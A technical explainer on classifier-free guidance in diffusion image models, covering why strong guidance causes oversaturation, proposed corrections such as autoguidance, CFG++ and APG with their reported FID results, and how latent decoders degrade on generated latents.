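Burnt colours arise because the sampler alters the model's learned score by design, whereas extra fingers come from errors in the score itself. Text-to-image systems exaggerate the prompt's effect at every denoising step because images otherwise tend to lack detail and follow the prompt only loosely. When the exaggeration is too strong, colours become garish, skin and fur look like plastic, and different starting noise produces nearly the same picture.

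### How classifier-free guidance works

The standard method is classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2021. During training, a program replaces some of the captions, often about one in ten, with an empty caption. The network therefore learns to estimate the clean image both with and without a prompt. At each sampling step, the sampler runs the network both ways and combines the two denoised estimates:

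guided estimate = u + w · (c − u)

Here u is the estimate without the prompt, c is the estimate with it, and w is the guidance scale. A scale of 0 gives u, which ignores the prompt, and a scale of 1 gives c. Scales between 0 and 1 interpolate between u and c, while scales above 1 extrapolate beyond c. The same formula works for noise predictions and for scores, since each is a shifted and rescaled version of the denoised estimate. *CFG++* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual range for text-to-image systems as 5 to 30.

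Suppose a pixel's value can range from −1 (black) to 1 (white), u is 0.2 and c is 0.6. At a scale of 7.5, the guided estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.2, far above the maximum. At a scale of 0.6, it is 0.44, which is valid.

At each step, the sampler moves the pixel only part of the way towards 3.2 and then computes new estimates. The gap between u and c also tends to shrink as the picture takes shape, because the picture already shows most of what the prompt specifies. But each oversized step pushes the noisy image towards brightness levels that never occurred in training, and the model computes all later estimates from that altered image.

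### Why guided sampling is not a proper diffusion process

By Bayes' rule, the score with a prompt y is the sum of two gradients:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The score with the prompt minus the score without it is therefore the gradient of log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability an ideal classifier would give to the prompt y after seeing the noisy image x. Guidance multiplies this gradient by w, so the guided score at any one noise level is the score of a sharpened density proportional to p(x) · p(y | x)ʷ.

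The sampler does not draw images from the sharpened density, because the density at each noise level is not a noised version of the density at zero noise. Suppose, in one dimension, that the values matching a prompt follow a Gaussian with variance 1, all values together follow a Gaussian with variance 4, and w is 3. With no noise, the sharpened density has an inverse variance of 3/1 − 2/4 = 2.5, so its variance is 0.4. Adding noise of variance 1 would raise that to 1.4. But the network learned its scores from the two original distributions, whose variances at that noise level are 2 and 5. The guided score therefore corresponds to a density with an inverse variance of 3/2 − 2/5 = 1.1, or a variance of about 0.91.

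These errors accumulate. If a deterministic sampler follows the guided scores exactly from heavy noise down to none, its output has a variance of 1 × (1/4)² = 0.0625, which is a sixteenth of the correct variance and less than a sixth of the sharpened density's. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, link this mismatch to distorted sampling paths, lost variety and oversaturated colours, but they also argue that guidance brings samples closer to the data.

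### Guidance as a remedy for outliers

Their argument starts with images made without guidance. Training penalises a diffusion model heavily for giving too little probability to any training image, but only lightly for spreading some probability around it. A network of limited size therefore learns a density that is too wide, and the same excess smoothness produces samples between modes. Many unguided samples fall in the outer regions of this density, which the network has learned poorly.

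Karras and colleagues illustrate the effect of guidance with points in a plane. The data form two classes, each a thin, branching shape. A small diffusion model trained on them generates many points outside the branches. Classifier-free guidance at a scale of 4 removes these stray points but also leaves whole branches near the other class empty.

The explanation is that the prediction made without a prompt is worse than the one made with it. Predicting without a prompt is harder because the network has to cover every class at once, and this task usually gets only a small part of the training. On ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, the EDM2-S model has an FID of 2.56 when it receives the class and 11.67 when it does not. The density learned without the class is therefore even wider than the density learned with it. Guidance moves samples towards points where the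 ratio of the better density to the worse one is high. This ratio falls with distance from the data, so guidance pulls samples towards the data as well as towards the class.

If that is right, the improvement does not depend on the prompt, and guiding with a weaker copy of the same model should work just as well. Karras and colleagues call this autoguidance. Both networks receive the same class, but the guiding network is smaller and less trained. In the two-dimensional example, autoguidance removed the stray points and kept all the branches. Lengthening every score vector, which resembles truncating GAN codes, left the outer branches empty.

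With EDM2-S at 512 by 512 pixels, autoguidance lowered FID from 2.56 to 1.34, while the best result for ordinary guidance was 2.23. Training the guiding network for less time mattered more than making it smaller. Reducing only the training gave an FID of 1.51, and reducing only the size gave 2.13. Autoguidance also works without class labels, where it lowered FID from 11.67 to 3.86.

Researchers ran a controlled experiment to test whether the two networks must share the same kind of error. They damaged a good model (FID 2.56) either by randomly switching off some internal units (dropout) or by adding extra noise to the input. They then guided a mildly damaged copy with a more heavily damaged one.

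| Damage | FID of the mildly damaged copy | FID of the heavily damaged copy | Best FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in both | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 |
| Extra noise in both | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 |
| Dropout in one, extra noise in the other | 4.98 or 3.96 | 9.73 or 15.00 | No improvement |

Guidance undid almost all of the damage when both models were damaged in the same way, but when the damage differed, the best scale was 1, which means no guidance. This is good evidence that guidance can cancel an error by extrapolating away from a worse version of it. It is weaker evidence that ordinary guidance helps for the same reason, because dropping the prompt changes the task as well as how well the model fits the data.

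### Guidance as a cause of drift

Chung and colleagues attribute the error to extrapolation. In their account, u and c both lie near the data manifold. Interpolating between them keeps the result on the manifold, but extrapolating beyond c moves it off. They observed that under ordinary guidance, the denoised estimates shift suddenly and become intensely saturated early in sampling.

Their correction, CFG++, changes one term. A deterministic sampling step has two parts: it computes a denoised estimate, and then it adds noise back to reach the next, slightly lower noise level. With aₜ as the share of the squared signal that remains at step t, the step is

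xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · (denoised estimate) + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · (predicted noise)

Ordinary guidance uses the guided noise prediction both to estimate the denoised image and to add noise back. CFG++ also uses a guided prediction for the estimate, with a scale λ between 0 and 1, but it adds back the noise predicted without the prompt.

A scale this small is enough for CFG++ because it doesn't apply guidance to the noise it adds back. In ordinary guidance, making the denoised estimate brighter also makes the predicted noise correspondingly darker, so adding that noise back removes most of the change.

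The two methods can therefore produce the same step. Suppose the pixel above moves from aₜ = 0.50 to aₜ₋₁ = 0.55. CFG++ with λ = 0.6 uses a denoised estimate of 0.44, while ordinary guidance at a scale of about 6.3 uses an estimate of 2.7, yet both arrive at the same noisy pixel. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary guidance with a suitable scale at each step has the same effect as CFG++, but note that nobody had proposed that schedule. The equivalent scale falls to λ at the last step, where the sampler adds no noise back. CFG++ thus differs from ordinary guidance in how strongly it guides at each step, and the resemblance of one estimate to an interpolation cannot by itself explain the benefit.

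The assumption about the manifold is also doubtful. Interpolation stays on a surface only if the surface is flat between the two points, so Chung and colleagues assume that the manifold consists of flat pieces. Even then, u and c would have to lie on the same piece, and they can depict different things. In *TCFG*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues found that SDXL drew a feather with a prompt and a tree without one, starting from the same noise. A blend of the two is not a natural photograph of either. Early denoised estimates are also blurry averages, which are off the manifold even before interpolation. Interpolation does keep pixels in the valid range if those of u and c are, because an interpolated value always lies between the two values it comes from.

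To compare results fairly, Chung and colleagues paired the guidance scales that gave the most similar images from the same starting noise. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 10,000 captions. The table also includes the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption.

| Ordinary scale and matched λ | FID, ordinary | FID, CFG++ | CLIP score, ordinary | CLIP score, CFG++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
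| 2.0 and 0.2 | 13.84 | 12.75 | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| 5.0 and 0.4 | 15.08 | 14.95 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| 7.5 and 0.6 | 17.71 | 17.47 | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| 9.0 and 0.8 | 20.01 | 19.34 | 0.312 | 0.313 |
| 12.5 and 1.0 | 21.23 | 20.88 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

CFG++ did better in every row, but after the first row it lowered FID by less than 4%. Its own FID rose from 12.75 to 20.88 as λ went from 0.2 to 1.0, although λ stayed within the range that should keep estimates on the manifold. Most of the rise in FID at high scales must therefore have a cause other than estimates leaving the manifold. Above a scale of 5, extra guidance hardly improved either method's CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption.

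The gains from CFG++ are clearer in other uses, such as editing photographs. An editing program often runs the sampler backwards to find starting noise that would reproduce the photograph. Ordinary guidance magnifies the errors of this reversal, and CFG++ reconstructed photographs much more faithfully at all the guidance scales tested.

### Low scales and high scales

The two accounts partly describe different scales, since a little guidance brings the outputs closer to the data and a lot takes them farther away. EDM2-S has an FID of 2.56 without guidance, and Karras and colleagues got their best result with ordinary guidance, 2.23, at a scale of only 1.4. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) reports an FID of 10.42 for the same model at a scale of 4. The test settings may differ, but that is unlikely to explain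 such a large difference.

Karras and colleagues write that guidance overshoots and leaves a distribution narrower than the true one. Their own method, autoguidance, also produced excessive saturation at a scale of 4. Its guiding network was given the same class label as the main one, so a mismatch between prompted and unprompted predictions can't be the only cause. Extrapolating far enough from any second prediction seems sufficient to cause oversaturation.

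Guidance can also move a sample closer to the data in one respect and further from it in another. In the plane, it pulled points onto the branches but also pushed them along the branches, away from the other class. Similarly, an image can gain a sharper outline and lose its natural colours in the same step.

Precision and recall help to distinguish implausible images from missing variety at high guidance scales. Precision is the share of generated images that land near real ones in the space of a network's features, and low precision suggests implausible images. Recall is the share of real images that land near generated ones, and low recall suggests missing variety. Sadat and colleagues tested DiT-XL/2, another ImageNet model, at a scale of 4 and found a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.35. By these measures, nearly all the images resembled real photographs, but they covered a small part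 of the range. However, the features may not register colour well, so precision could miss oversaturation. At the same scale, images from EDM2-S had an average saturation of 0.46, which a better form of guidance reduced to 0.33. High FID at high scales therefore reflects lost variety at least as much as individual images that leave the support.

### Removing the component that raises contrast

That better form of guidance is adaptive projected guidance (APG), which Sadat and colleagues designed to allow high scales without burnt colours. They rewrite the guided estimate as

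c + (w − 1) · Δ, where Δ = c − u

and split Δ into a part parallel to c and a part at right angles to it, treating each image as one long vector. Adding a multiple of c to c only multiplies every pixel by the same factor. With zero as mid-grey, a factor above 1 makes bright pixels brighter and dark pixels darker, as turning up the contrast on a screen does. APG removes the parallel part or shrinks it.

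In a two-pixel example, let c be (0.6, −0.2) and u be (0.2, −0.2), so Δ is (0.4, 0). The parallel part of Δ is 0.6 times c, or (0.36, −0.12), and the remainder is (0.04, 0.12). At a scale of 7.5, ordinary guidance gives (3.2, −0.2). The parallel part alone would multiply c by 4.9. Removing the parallel part gives (0.86, 0.58), and both values are valid. However, the second pixel has changed considerably even though the prompt made no difference to it, so the projection does more than remove an unwanted effect. This side effect is unusually large with two pixels, while in a real image it spreads over many thousands of values.

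APG also shortens Δ whenever its length exceeds a limit r, and subtracts a fraction of the guidance from earlier steps so that the sampler does not keep pushing in the same direction. The extra arithmetic takes about 0.45 milliseconds per step for SDXL, compared with 130 milliseconds for running the network.

Sadat and colleagues found that their method lowered FID and saturation on all five models they tested. For EDM2-S at a guidance scale of 4, FID fell from 10.42 to 6.49, and recall rose from 0.48 to 0.62. For SDXL at a guidance scale of 15, saturation fell from 0.28 to 0.18, but FID fell only from 26.29 to 25.35. They then removed one part of the method at a time, using EDM2-S.

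| Version | FID | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 10.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Full APG | 6.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| APG without projection | 6.63 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| APG without the length limit | 7.93 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| APG without the correction for earlier steps | 6.85 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The projection, which gives the method its name, improved FID by only 0.14 points, while the length limit improved it by ten times as much. Even without the projection, the method achieved about two thirds of its full reduction in saturation. Much of the improvement evidently comes from shortening the guidance, though the geometric argument explains it by the guidance's direction.

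The choice of direction is also unsettled. Sadat and colleagues found that projection has almost no effect when it removes the part of the guidance parallel to the predicted noise instead of the denoised estimate. Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, nonetheless derive a correction along that very direction. They ask when an added guidance field g leaves the model's density p unchanged at each moment, and the condition is

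∇ · g + g · ∇ log p = 0

The first term, the divergence, measures how much guidance spreads samples apart or crowds them together locally. The second measures how fast guidance carries them towards higher or lower density. Calculating the divergence during sampling would have taken too much computation, so the researchers shrank the part of g parallel to the score, which points in the opposite direction to the predicted noise. On Stable Diffusion 3, this alone lowered FID from 32.64 to 31.39 and saturation from 0.52 to 0.50. The small change in saturation agrees with what Sadat and colleagues saw.

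*Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a similar step. Cutting the part of the guidance along the unprompted score to a tenth reduced saturation on SDXL from 0.27 to 0.19. The paper's comparison with other methods needs caution, because most of its figures for ordinary guidance and APG on three older models match those of Sadat and colleagues exactly, so they are not an independent test. The paper also describes CFG++ as a projection, but Chung and colleagues define it differently.

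### Damping the unprompted score

Kwon and colleagues correct the unprompted prediction instead of the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. Near the data manifold, the score points almost straight towards it. Any part of the score that runs along the manifold is tangential. In 17,000 samples from Stable Diffusion 1.5, they found that the strongest directions in the prompted and unprompted scores agree well and the weaker ones agree less. They interpret the weaker directions as tangential and remove them from the unprompted score, which they call tangential damping.

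The method works on one image at a time. It makes the two scores the rows of a matrix and uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction that best represents both. It then keeps only the part of the unprompted score along that direction.

The geometry has a simple consequence. If the two scores have equal length, the shared direction is that of their average, and the method replaces u with (u + c)/2. Substituting this into the guidance formula gives

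c + ((w − 1)/2) · (c − u)

This is ordinary guidance with the scale's excess over 1 cut in half, so a scale of 7.5 becomes 4.25. The two scores probably have similar lengths in practice, because both are estimates of the same noise. Part of the benefit may therefore come from weaker guidance rather than from any property of the manifold.

The gains vary widely between models. FID fell from 13.26 to 13.12 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 13.36 to 12.65 on SDXL and from 16.66 to 13.74 on Stable Diffusion 3, and the CLIP score did not change. On DiT, recall rose from 0.13 to 0.19 with no loss of precision. A simple reduction in scale could also explain these results, since Chung and colleagues saw FID fall and the CLIP score barely move when they lowered a high scale. A comparison with ordinary guidance at half the excess would help to test this explanation. Kwon and colleagues also combined their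 method with CFG++ on SDXL, where FID fell from 13.97 to 13.44. They report that damping sometimes breaks an image's structure when the original is badly wrong, and they have no proof that the manifold they assume exists at intermediate noise levels.

### The effect of dimension and the number of prompts

All these corrections treat distortion as something guidance inevitably produces. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance*, proved that in one setting it disappears. Their data form two equally common Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, centred at m and −m, and the distance between the centres grows in proportion to √d. They assume that the sampler has the exact scores. For the cluster at m, guidance adds a term proportional to

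m · (1 − tanh(k · x·m))

where k is a positive number that depends on the noise level. Once x lies clearly on the side of m, tanh is close to 1 and the term vanishes, because the predictions with and without the class now agree. In high dimension, this happens while plenty of noise remains. The remaining steps are then practically unguided, and they erase whatever overshoot the early steps caused.

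In simulations by Pavasovic and colleagues with 200 dimensions, guidance recovered the correct distribution even at a scale of 21. With 5 dimensions, the samples overshot the centre, and their spread fell from 1.00 to about 0.83. The theory predicts a relative overshoot of the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For the 8,192 numbers of a VA-VAE latent, that would be about 1%, far too little to explain burnt colours. Either real scores are too inexact for the result to apply, or real prompts do not behave like two distant clusters. Pavasovic and colleagues emphasise the first possibility and say their theory can't explain why guidance improves images, since exact scores would make guidance unnecessary.

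Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026) examined the second possibility in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*. They kept the exact scores but allowed M clusters. If M grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension d, distortion still vanishes. If M grows exponentially, as e^(βd) with β fixed, the distortion remains however high the dimension is. They also studied classes that vary continuously, as in the example with variances of 1 and 4. For these classes, guidance always pushes the mean outward and shrinks the variance, in any dimension. The push continues to the end because the predictions with and without the prompt never fully agree.

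Ventura and colleagues argue that real systems have enough classes because ImageNet has about a thousand concepts and a prompt may combine three to five of them. Five concepts give roughly 10¹⁵ combinations, but in 8,192 dimensions this gives a β of only about 0.004, and they calculate that distortion is weak when β is small. The effective dimension of images is probably much lower than 8,192, which would raise β, though nobody has measured by how much. Continuous classes seem a better model, because "a dog" and "a brown dog" describe overlapping sets of images, and no amount of denoising makes one prompt certain and the other impossible. The researchers reach a similar view and propose that overlap between classes, rather than dimension itself, causes distortion.

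Stable Diffusion 1.5 behaves as this theory predicts. In a test with 50 prompts and 20 images per prompt, stronger guidance moved the average image away from the average without guidance and made the images for each prompt more alike. The experiment can't show that overlap is the cause, because the network's scores are also inexact.

### Changing the scale during sampling

If the two predictions agree at some noise levels and differ at others, a constant scale is unlikely to be ideal. In 2024, Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed applying guidance only at middle noise levels. In their experiments, guidance during the noisiest steps greatly reduced variety, and guidance during the last steps made little difference. The prompt still determines the overall layout at high noise, so strong guidance there steers most samples towards a few standard compositions. According to Karras and colleagues,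 limiting guidance to the middle levels lowered the best FID of EDM2-S from 2.23 to 1.68 and allowed a higher scale of 2.1.

Later proposals all weaken guidance towards the end of sampling but differ on how strong it should be at the beginning. Esmati and colleagues start at full strength and let the scale fall steeply. They measured the divergence of the guidance field and found that it rises sharply in the last few steps. Their full method, AdaMaG, combines this schedule with the damping along the score. Damping alone lowered the FID of Stable Diffusion 3 by 1.25 points, and adding the schedule lowered it by another 2.1. Recall rose from 0.68 to 0.72, so strong early guidance did not reduce variety relative to a constant scale. They found interval guidance difficult to tune on the same models, so it is still unclear how strong guidance should be in the early steps.

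Ventura and colleagues go further and recommend what they call negative guidance in the later steps. Their zero corresponds to a scale of 1 in the usual notation, so their negative values are scales between 0 and 1, where the sampler interpolates between the conditional and unconditional predictions. In their theory, a scale below 1 widens the distribution and can reverse the shrinkage from earlier steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a schedule that used such scales in 70% of the steps produced more varied images than sampling without guidance, and the images matched the prompt about as well. The test covered 50 prompts and did not measure whether the images looked good.

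Pavasovic and colleagues multiply the guidance term by the length of the difference between the two score predictions, raised to a power, usually 0.9. Guidance therefore weakens when the predictions are nearly equal. In their theory, this power-law guidance reduces both the overshoot and the loss of variance.

### Gains and costs in 2026

Esmati and colleagues tested several corrections on three text-to-image models from 2024, with 5,000 captions and five repetitions for each setting. The table gives FID at a usual and a high guidance scale. Rectified-CFG++ adapts CFG++ to models of this type and roughly doubles the number of network runs.

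| Model and scale | Ordinary | APG, default settings | APG, tuned | Rectified-CFG++ | AdaMaG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, 7 | 32.62 | 34.51 | 32.71 | 30.41 | 30.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 15 | 39.19 | 41.61 | 34.80 | 33.36 | 32.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 7 | 35.61 | 43.41 | 42.25 | 34.43 | 32.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 15 | 52.65 | 51.06 | 37.31 | 44.46 | 40.78 |
| Flux, 2 | 36.31 | 35.04 | 34.72 | 35.85 | 35.57 |
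| Flux, 3 | 37.85 | 35.16 | 35.04 | 36.39 | 35.01 |

At a scale of 15, tuned APG made a large difference on both versions of Stable Diffusion. But ordinary guidance at 7 had a better FID than tuned APG at either scale, so someone who cares only about FID could keep ordinary guidance and lower the scale. APG's default settings did not transfer well. On Stable Diffusion 3 at 15, they gave more saturation than ordinary guidance (0.639 against 0.583). On Flux, which was trained to reproduce the effect of guidance in a single run, the scales are much lower and the methods differ little.

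AdaMaG and Rectified-CFG++ improved on ordinary guidance in every row. Images made with AdaMaG also matched their prompts better on a test of colours and textures. The test's colour score for Stable Diffusion 3 rose from 0.74 to 0.81, though colour accuracy is hard to compare across studies. In a small study with 30 people and 30 prompts, viewers preferred AdaMaG 60% of the time and ordinary guidance 10% of the time. AdaMaG's inventors ran all these tests, and no other group has yet repeated them.

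Pavasovic and colleagues compared methods near the guidance scales where each gives its best FID. The results below are for EDM2-S and a text-to-image model with 1.6 billion parameters.

| Method | EDM2-S: FID | Precision | Recall | Text-to-image: FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 2.29 | 0.751 | 0.582 | 5.20 | 0.629 | 0.594 |
| Guidance interval | 1.87 | 0.760 | 0.598 | 5.00 | 0.609 | 0.602 |
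| APG | 2.13 | 0.756 | 0.640 | 5.23 | 0.614 | 0.631 |
| CFG++ | not tested | not tested | not tested | 4.85 | 0.632 | 0.629 |
| Power-law guidance | 1.93 | 0.780 | 0.631 | 4.81 | 0.621 | 0.619 |

Every correction raised recall on both models, so none of them improved images by reducing variety. APG raised recall most but barely improved FID. On the text-to-image model, precision fell slightly with APG, the interval and power-law guidance, which suggests that some of the recovered variety came from less plausible images. However, on a second text-to-image model in the same study, the interval, CFG++ and power-law guidance all had lower recall than ordinary guidance.

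Among these methods, autoguidance has the best reported FID for EDM2-S, 1.34. Its sample images vary more than those from ordinary guidance, though Karras and colleagues did not measure recall. The method needs a second, weaker network trained on the same data, which added only 3.6% to the compute used to train EDM2-S. Developers of large text-to-image systems rarely release such a network. Many also change the training data partway through, so an early copy of the model, used as the weaker network, may have different errors from the finished one.

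Saturation should match real photographs or the style the user requested, and a correction can reduce it too far. Jia and colleagues found that APG gave some images a haze and that CFG++ made some look washed out. A user who requests a neon sign at night wants strong colour, and a method that reduces saturation in every image may move the picture away from that request and towards the average photograph.

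## Decoders that receive latents they were not trained on

Guidance distorts an image during sampling, and in latent diffusion the decoder can add further errors afterwards. The decoder was trained on latents of real photographs, so it may blur fine textures or add visible artefacts when the diffusion model produces a latent unlike those. Researchers first studied this problem in variational autoencoders, before latent diffusion existed.

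### Holes in the prior

A VAE generates images from latents z drawn from a standard Gaussian prior p(z), but its decoder trains on latents from the encoder, which gives each training image xₙ its own distribution q(z | xₙ). The average of these distributions over all N training images is the aggregate posterior:

q(z) = (1/N) · Σₙ q(z | xₙ)

The decoder trains on latents from the aggregate posterior, which may give almost no probability to some regions that the prior covers. *D2C* (Sinha, Meng and colleagues, 2021) defines a prior hole as a set of latents to which the prior gives a probability of at least δ and the aggregate posterior at most ε, where ε is smaller than δ.

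Suppose each latent is a single number, and the encoder places half the training images near −1 and the other half near +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each half. If we generate images by decoding draws from a standard Gaussian, about 38% of them will come from latents between −0.5 and 0.5. Only about three in ten million of the latents used to train the decoder fall in that range.

VAE training does penalise this mismatch, but only as part of a larger quantity. The penalty is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the encoder's distributions from the prior. This divergence is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. In 2016, Matthew Hoffman and Matthew Johnson split the penalty into two parts:

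average KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)] = KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)] + I(x; z)

The first part of the penalty is the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. The second part is the mutual information, which measures how much a latent reveals about the image it came from. Reducing the whole penalty to zero would remove the mismatch, but it would also give every image the same encoding, so the decoder could not reconstruct any of them.

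### Samples from the holes

Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, used the mismatch to deliberately produce bad samples. They trained VAEs on coloured handwritten digits, on photographs of celebrity faces and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then drew latents from the prior, estimated each one's density under the aggregate posterior, and decoded those with low density.

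The resulting digits had thickened lines. The faces and CIFAR-10 images had strong white backgrounds, and the VAE assigned them higher likelihoods than real images. On a t-SNE map, the latents behind the bad samples were scattered throughout the region that the prior covers, and the encoded images left large pockets of that region empty. As far as such a map can show, the bad samples did not come from a single zone, so excluding one part of the latent space, such as everything beyond a certain radius, would not have removed them.

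Giving the encoder a much more flexible family of distributions did not reduce the mismatch. The choice of output model, which determines how training scores the decoder's pixels, made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, the divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior was 44.7 with a Bernoulli output model and 256.7 with a quantised normal one. The quantised normal model reconstructed images better, but its samples were no better.

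This happens because of the balance between the two terms of the training objective. Rosca and colleagues show that the Bernoulli model gives the same learning signal as a normal distribution with its variance fixed at 1, whereas the quantised normal model can use a smaller variance. A pixel error e adds e²/(2σ²) to the loss, so reducing σ tenfold makes the same error add a hundred times as much, while the penalty on the encoder stays the same. Recording detail in the latents then reduces the loss more than keeping the encoder close to the prior does.

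This extra detail soon increases the mismatch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a latent can carry at most ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, of information about which image it came from. Once the mutual information reaches that limit, any further rise in the penalty must come from its first part, the divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior. With unlimited training images, the encodings could in principle be just as detailed and still fill the prior without gaps.

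Holes can also exist when the divergence is low. Sinha and colleagues prove this by cutting a standard Gaussian prior into thin slices of equal probability and having the aggregate posterior occupy every other slice. The divergence is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, and probability needs to move only a tiny distance to turn one distribution into the other. Yet nearly half of draws from the prior land in empty slices. The damage depends on how wide the holes are as well as how often samples fall into them. Holes this thin may be harmless, since a smooth decoder would give a sensible result between two occupied slices.

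### How diffusion moves the gap

Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by training a diffusion model on the encoded latents. Adding enough noise turns any set of latents into almost a standard Gaussian. At the heaviest noise level, the diffusion model therefore trains on the same distribution that supplies the starting noise for sampling. This leaves no hole at that noise level, so no penalty is needed to close one. GANs have the same advantage because the generator trains on random draws from the distribution used for sampling.

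In latent diffusion, the decoder receives latents unlike those it was trained on because the diffusion model turns noise into only an approximation of the distribution of encoded latents. A perfect model would reproduce that distribution exactly. In an ordinary VAE, the mismatch comes instead from sampling a fixed prior.

### A path from reconstruction to generation

Developers often judge an autoencoder by its reconstruction FID, which compares real photographs with their reconstructions. This test uses only encoded latents, so it doesn't measure how the decoder handles generated ones. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (Fang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a series of intermediate tests called generation-aware reconstruction.

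The procedure encodes a photograph as a latent z, adds noise ε to get a·z + b·ε, uses the generator to remove the noise, and decodes the result. The noise level is η = b/(a + b). The procedure is ordinary reconstruction at η = 0 and ordinary generation at η = 1, where nothing of the photograph remains. At noise levels in between, the latent keeps some of the photograph's content but also contains the generator's errors.

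The researchers applied this to more than a dozen published autoencoders, each with generators of two sizes. The table shows FID for four of the autoencoders, using the larger generator, SiT-XL, without guidance.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | η = 0.5 | η = 0.8 | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-VAE | 0.16 | 8.87 | 24.00 | 34.06 |
| SD-VAE | 0.73 | 8.27 | 20.43 | 25.91 |
| VA-VAE, 16 numbers per position | 0.30 | 4.32 | 6.30 | 8.57 |
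| DM-VAE | 0.72 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 4.65 |

FLUX-VAE had nearly the best reconstruction FID and the worst generation FID. Across all the autoencoders, the rank correlation between the two was −0.34, so reconstruction FID was a poor predictor of generation FID. With so few autoencoders, a correlation this weak could be chance, so it does not establish that better reconstruction generally makes generation worse. The FID at η = 0.8 had a rank correlation of 0.99 with generation FID.

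The correlation of 0.99 at η = 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks, because the procedure is already close to generation. From about η = 0.6, the output no longer preserves the structure of the source photograph. For one autoencoder, the procedure at 0.8 took 82% of the computing time of the full test. The correlation was 0.66 at η = 0.5, where the output still resembles its source, and zero at 0.1. The measure also can't show whether a high generation FID arises because the generator failed to learn the latents or because the decoder reacted badly to small errors in them.

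To isolate the generator's effect, Fang and colleagues kept one autoencoder, SD-VAE, and varied only the size of the generator, iMF, which produces a latent in a single step. They measured the distance between encoded and generated latents by applying the FID formula directly to the 4,096 numbers in each latent. This distance was 12% lower for the largest generator than for the smallest (91.55 versus 103.64), while generation FID without guidance was 43% lower (9.41 versus 16.41).

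They also passed both kinds of latent through the decoder and looked for the direction that best separated them. Separation became easier in deeper layers. At the decoder's first upsampling stage, the score reached 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They conclude that the decoder can amplify moderate differences between latents. But the score can also be high when the differences are too small to see, so it does not measure how much image quality declines.

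### What the bound implies

Fang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on generation FID:

√(generation FID) ≤ √(reconstruction FID) + L₁ · L₂ · √(latent distance)

L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the decoder and of Inception, which limit how fast their outputs can change. The proof has two steps. First, the square root of FID behaves like a distance, so the distance from real photographs to generated images is at most the distance from real photographs to reconstructions plus the distance from reconstructions to generated images. Second, the decoder followed by Inception can increase the distance between the two sets of latents by at most a factor of L₁ · L₂.

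The result assumes that encoded and generated latents both follow Gaussian distributions. If they don't, two sets of latents could have the same mean and covariance, and so a latent distance of zero, yet produce very different images. The bound is probably also loose. For the smallest iMF generator, it holds if L₁ · L₂ is at least 0.31, but the true product is probably much larger because a Lipschitz constant has to cover the worst case anywhere in the space. The researchers note that a smaller latent distance does not necessarily lower generation FID.

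The last term of the bound nevertheless suggests two kinds of remedy. One uses a better generator or a latent constraint to move generated latents to where the decoder is reliable, which reduces the latent distance. The other makes the decoder reliable on the latents the generator already produces, so the same deviation degrades the image less.

### Training the decoder on noisy latents

The simplest way to make a decoder tolerate unfamiliar latents is to add noise to the latents it is trained on. VAE training already does this to some extent, because the encoder's latents are randomly sampled. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder without this randomness, DINOv2, which was trained to recognise the content of images. It keeps DINOv2 unchanged and trains a decoder to reconstruct the pixels. Each training image therefore has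 exactly one latent, and the decoder gets no training on the space around it.

In one experiment, adding Gaussian noise of random strength to each latent before decoding lowered generation FID from 4.81 to 4.28 but raised reconstruction FID from 0.49 to 0.57. The method loses detail because two photographs that differ only in fine texture may have latents that are closer together than the width of the noise. A noisy latent could then have come from either photograph, so the decoder learns to leave out the texture that distinguishes them.

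*Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows how fragile a decoder can be without such training. Its autoencoder adds the missing fine detail to the features of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. A latent has 768 numbers at each of 256 positions, as many as the colour image itself. The paper reports accuracy as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which a 10-point increase means one-tenth the squared error. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to the latents lowered the PSNR of the reconstructions from 32.32 to 17.72, which is about a 29-fold increase in squared error.

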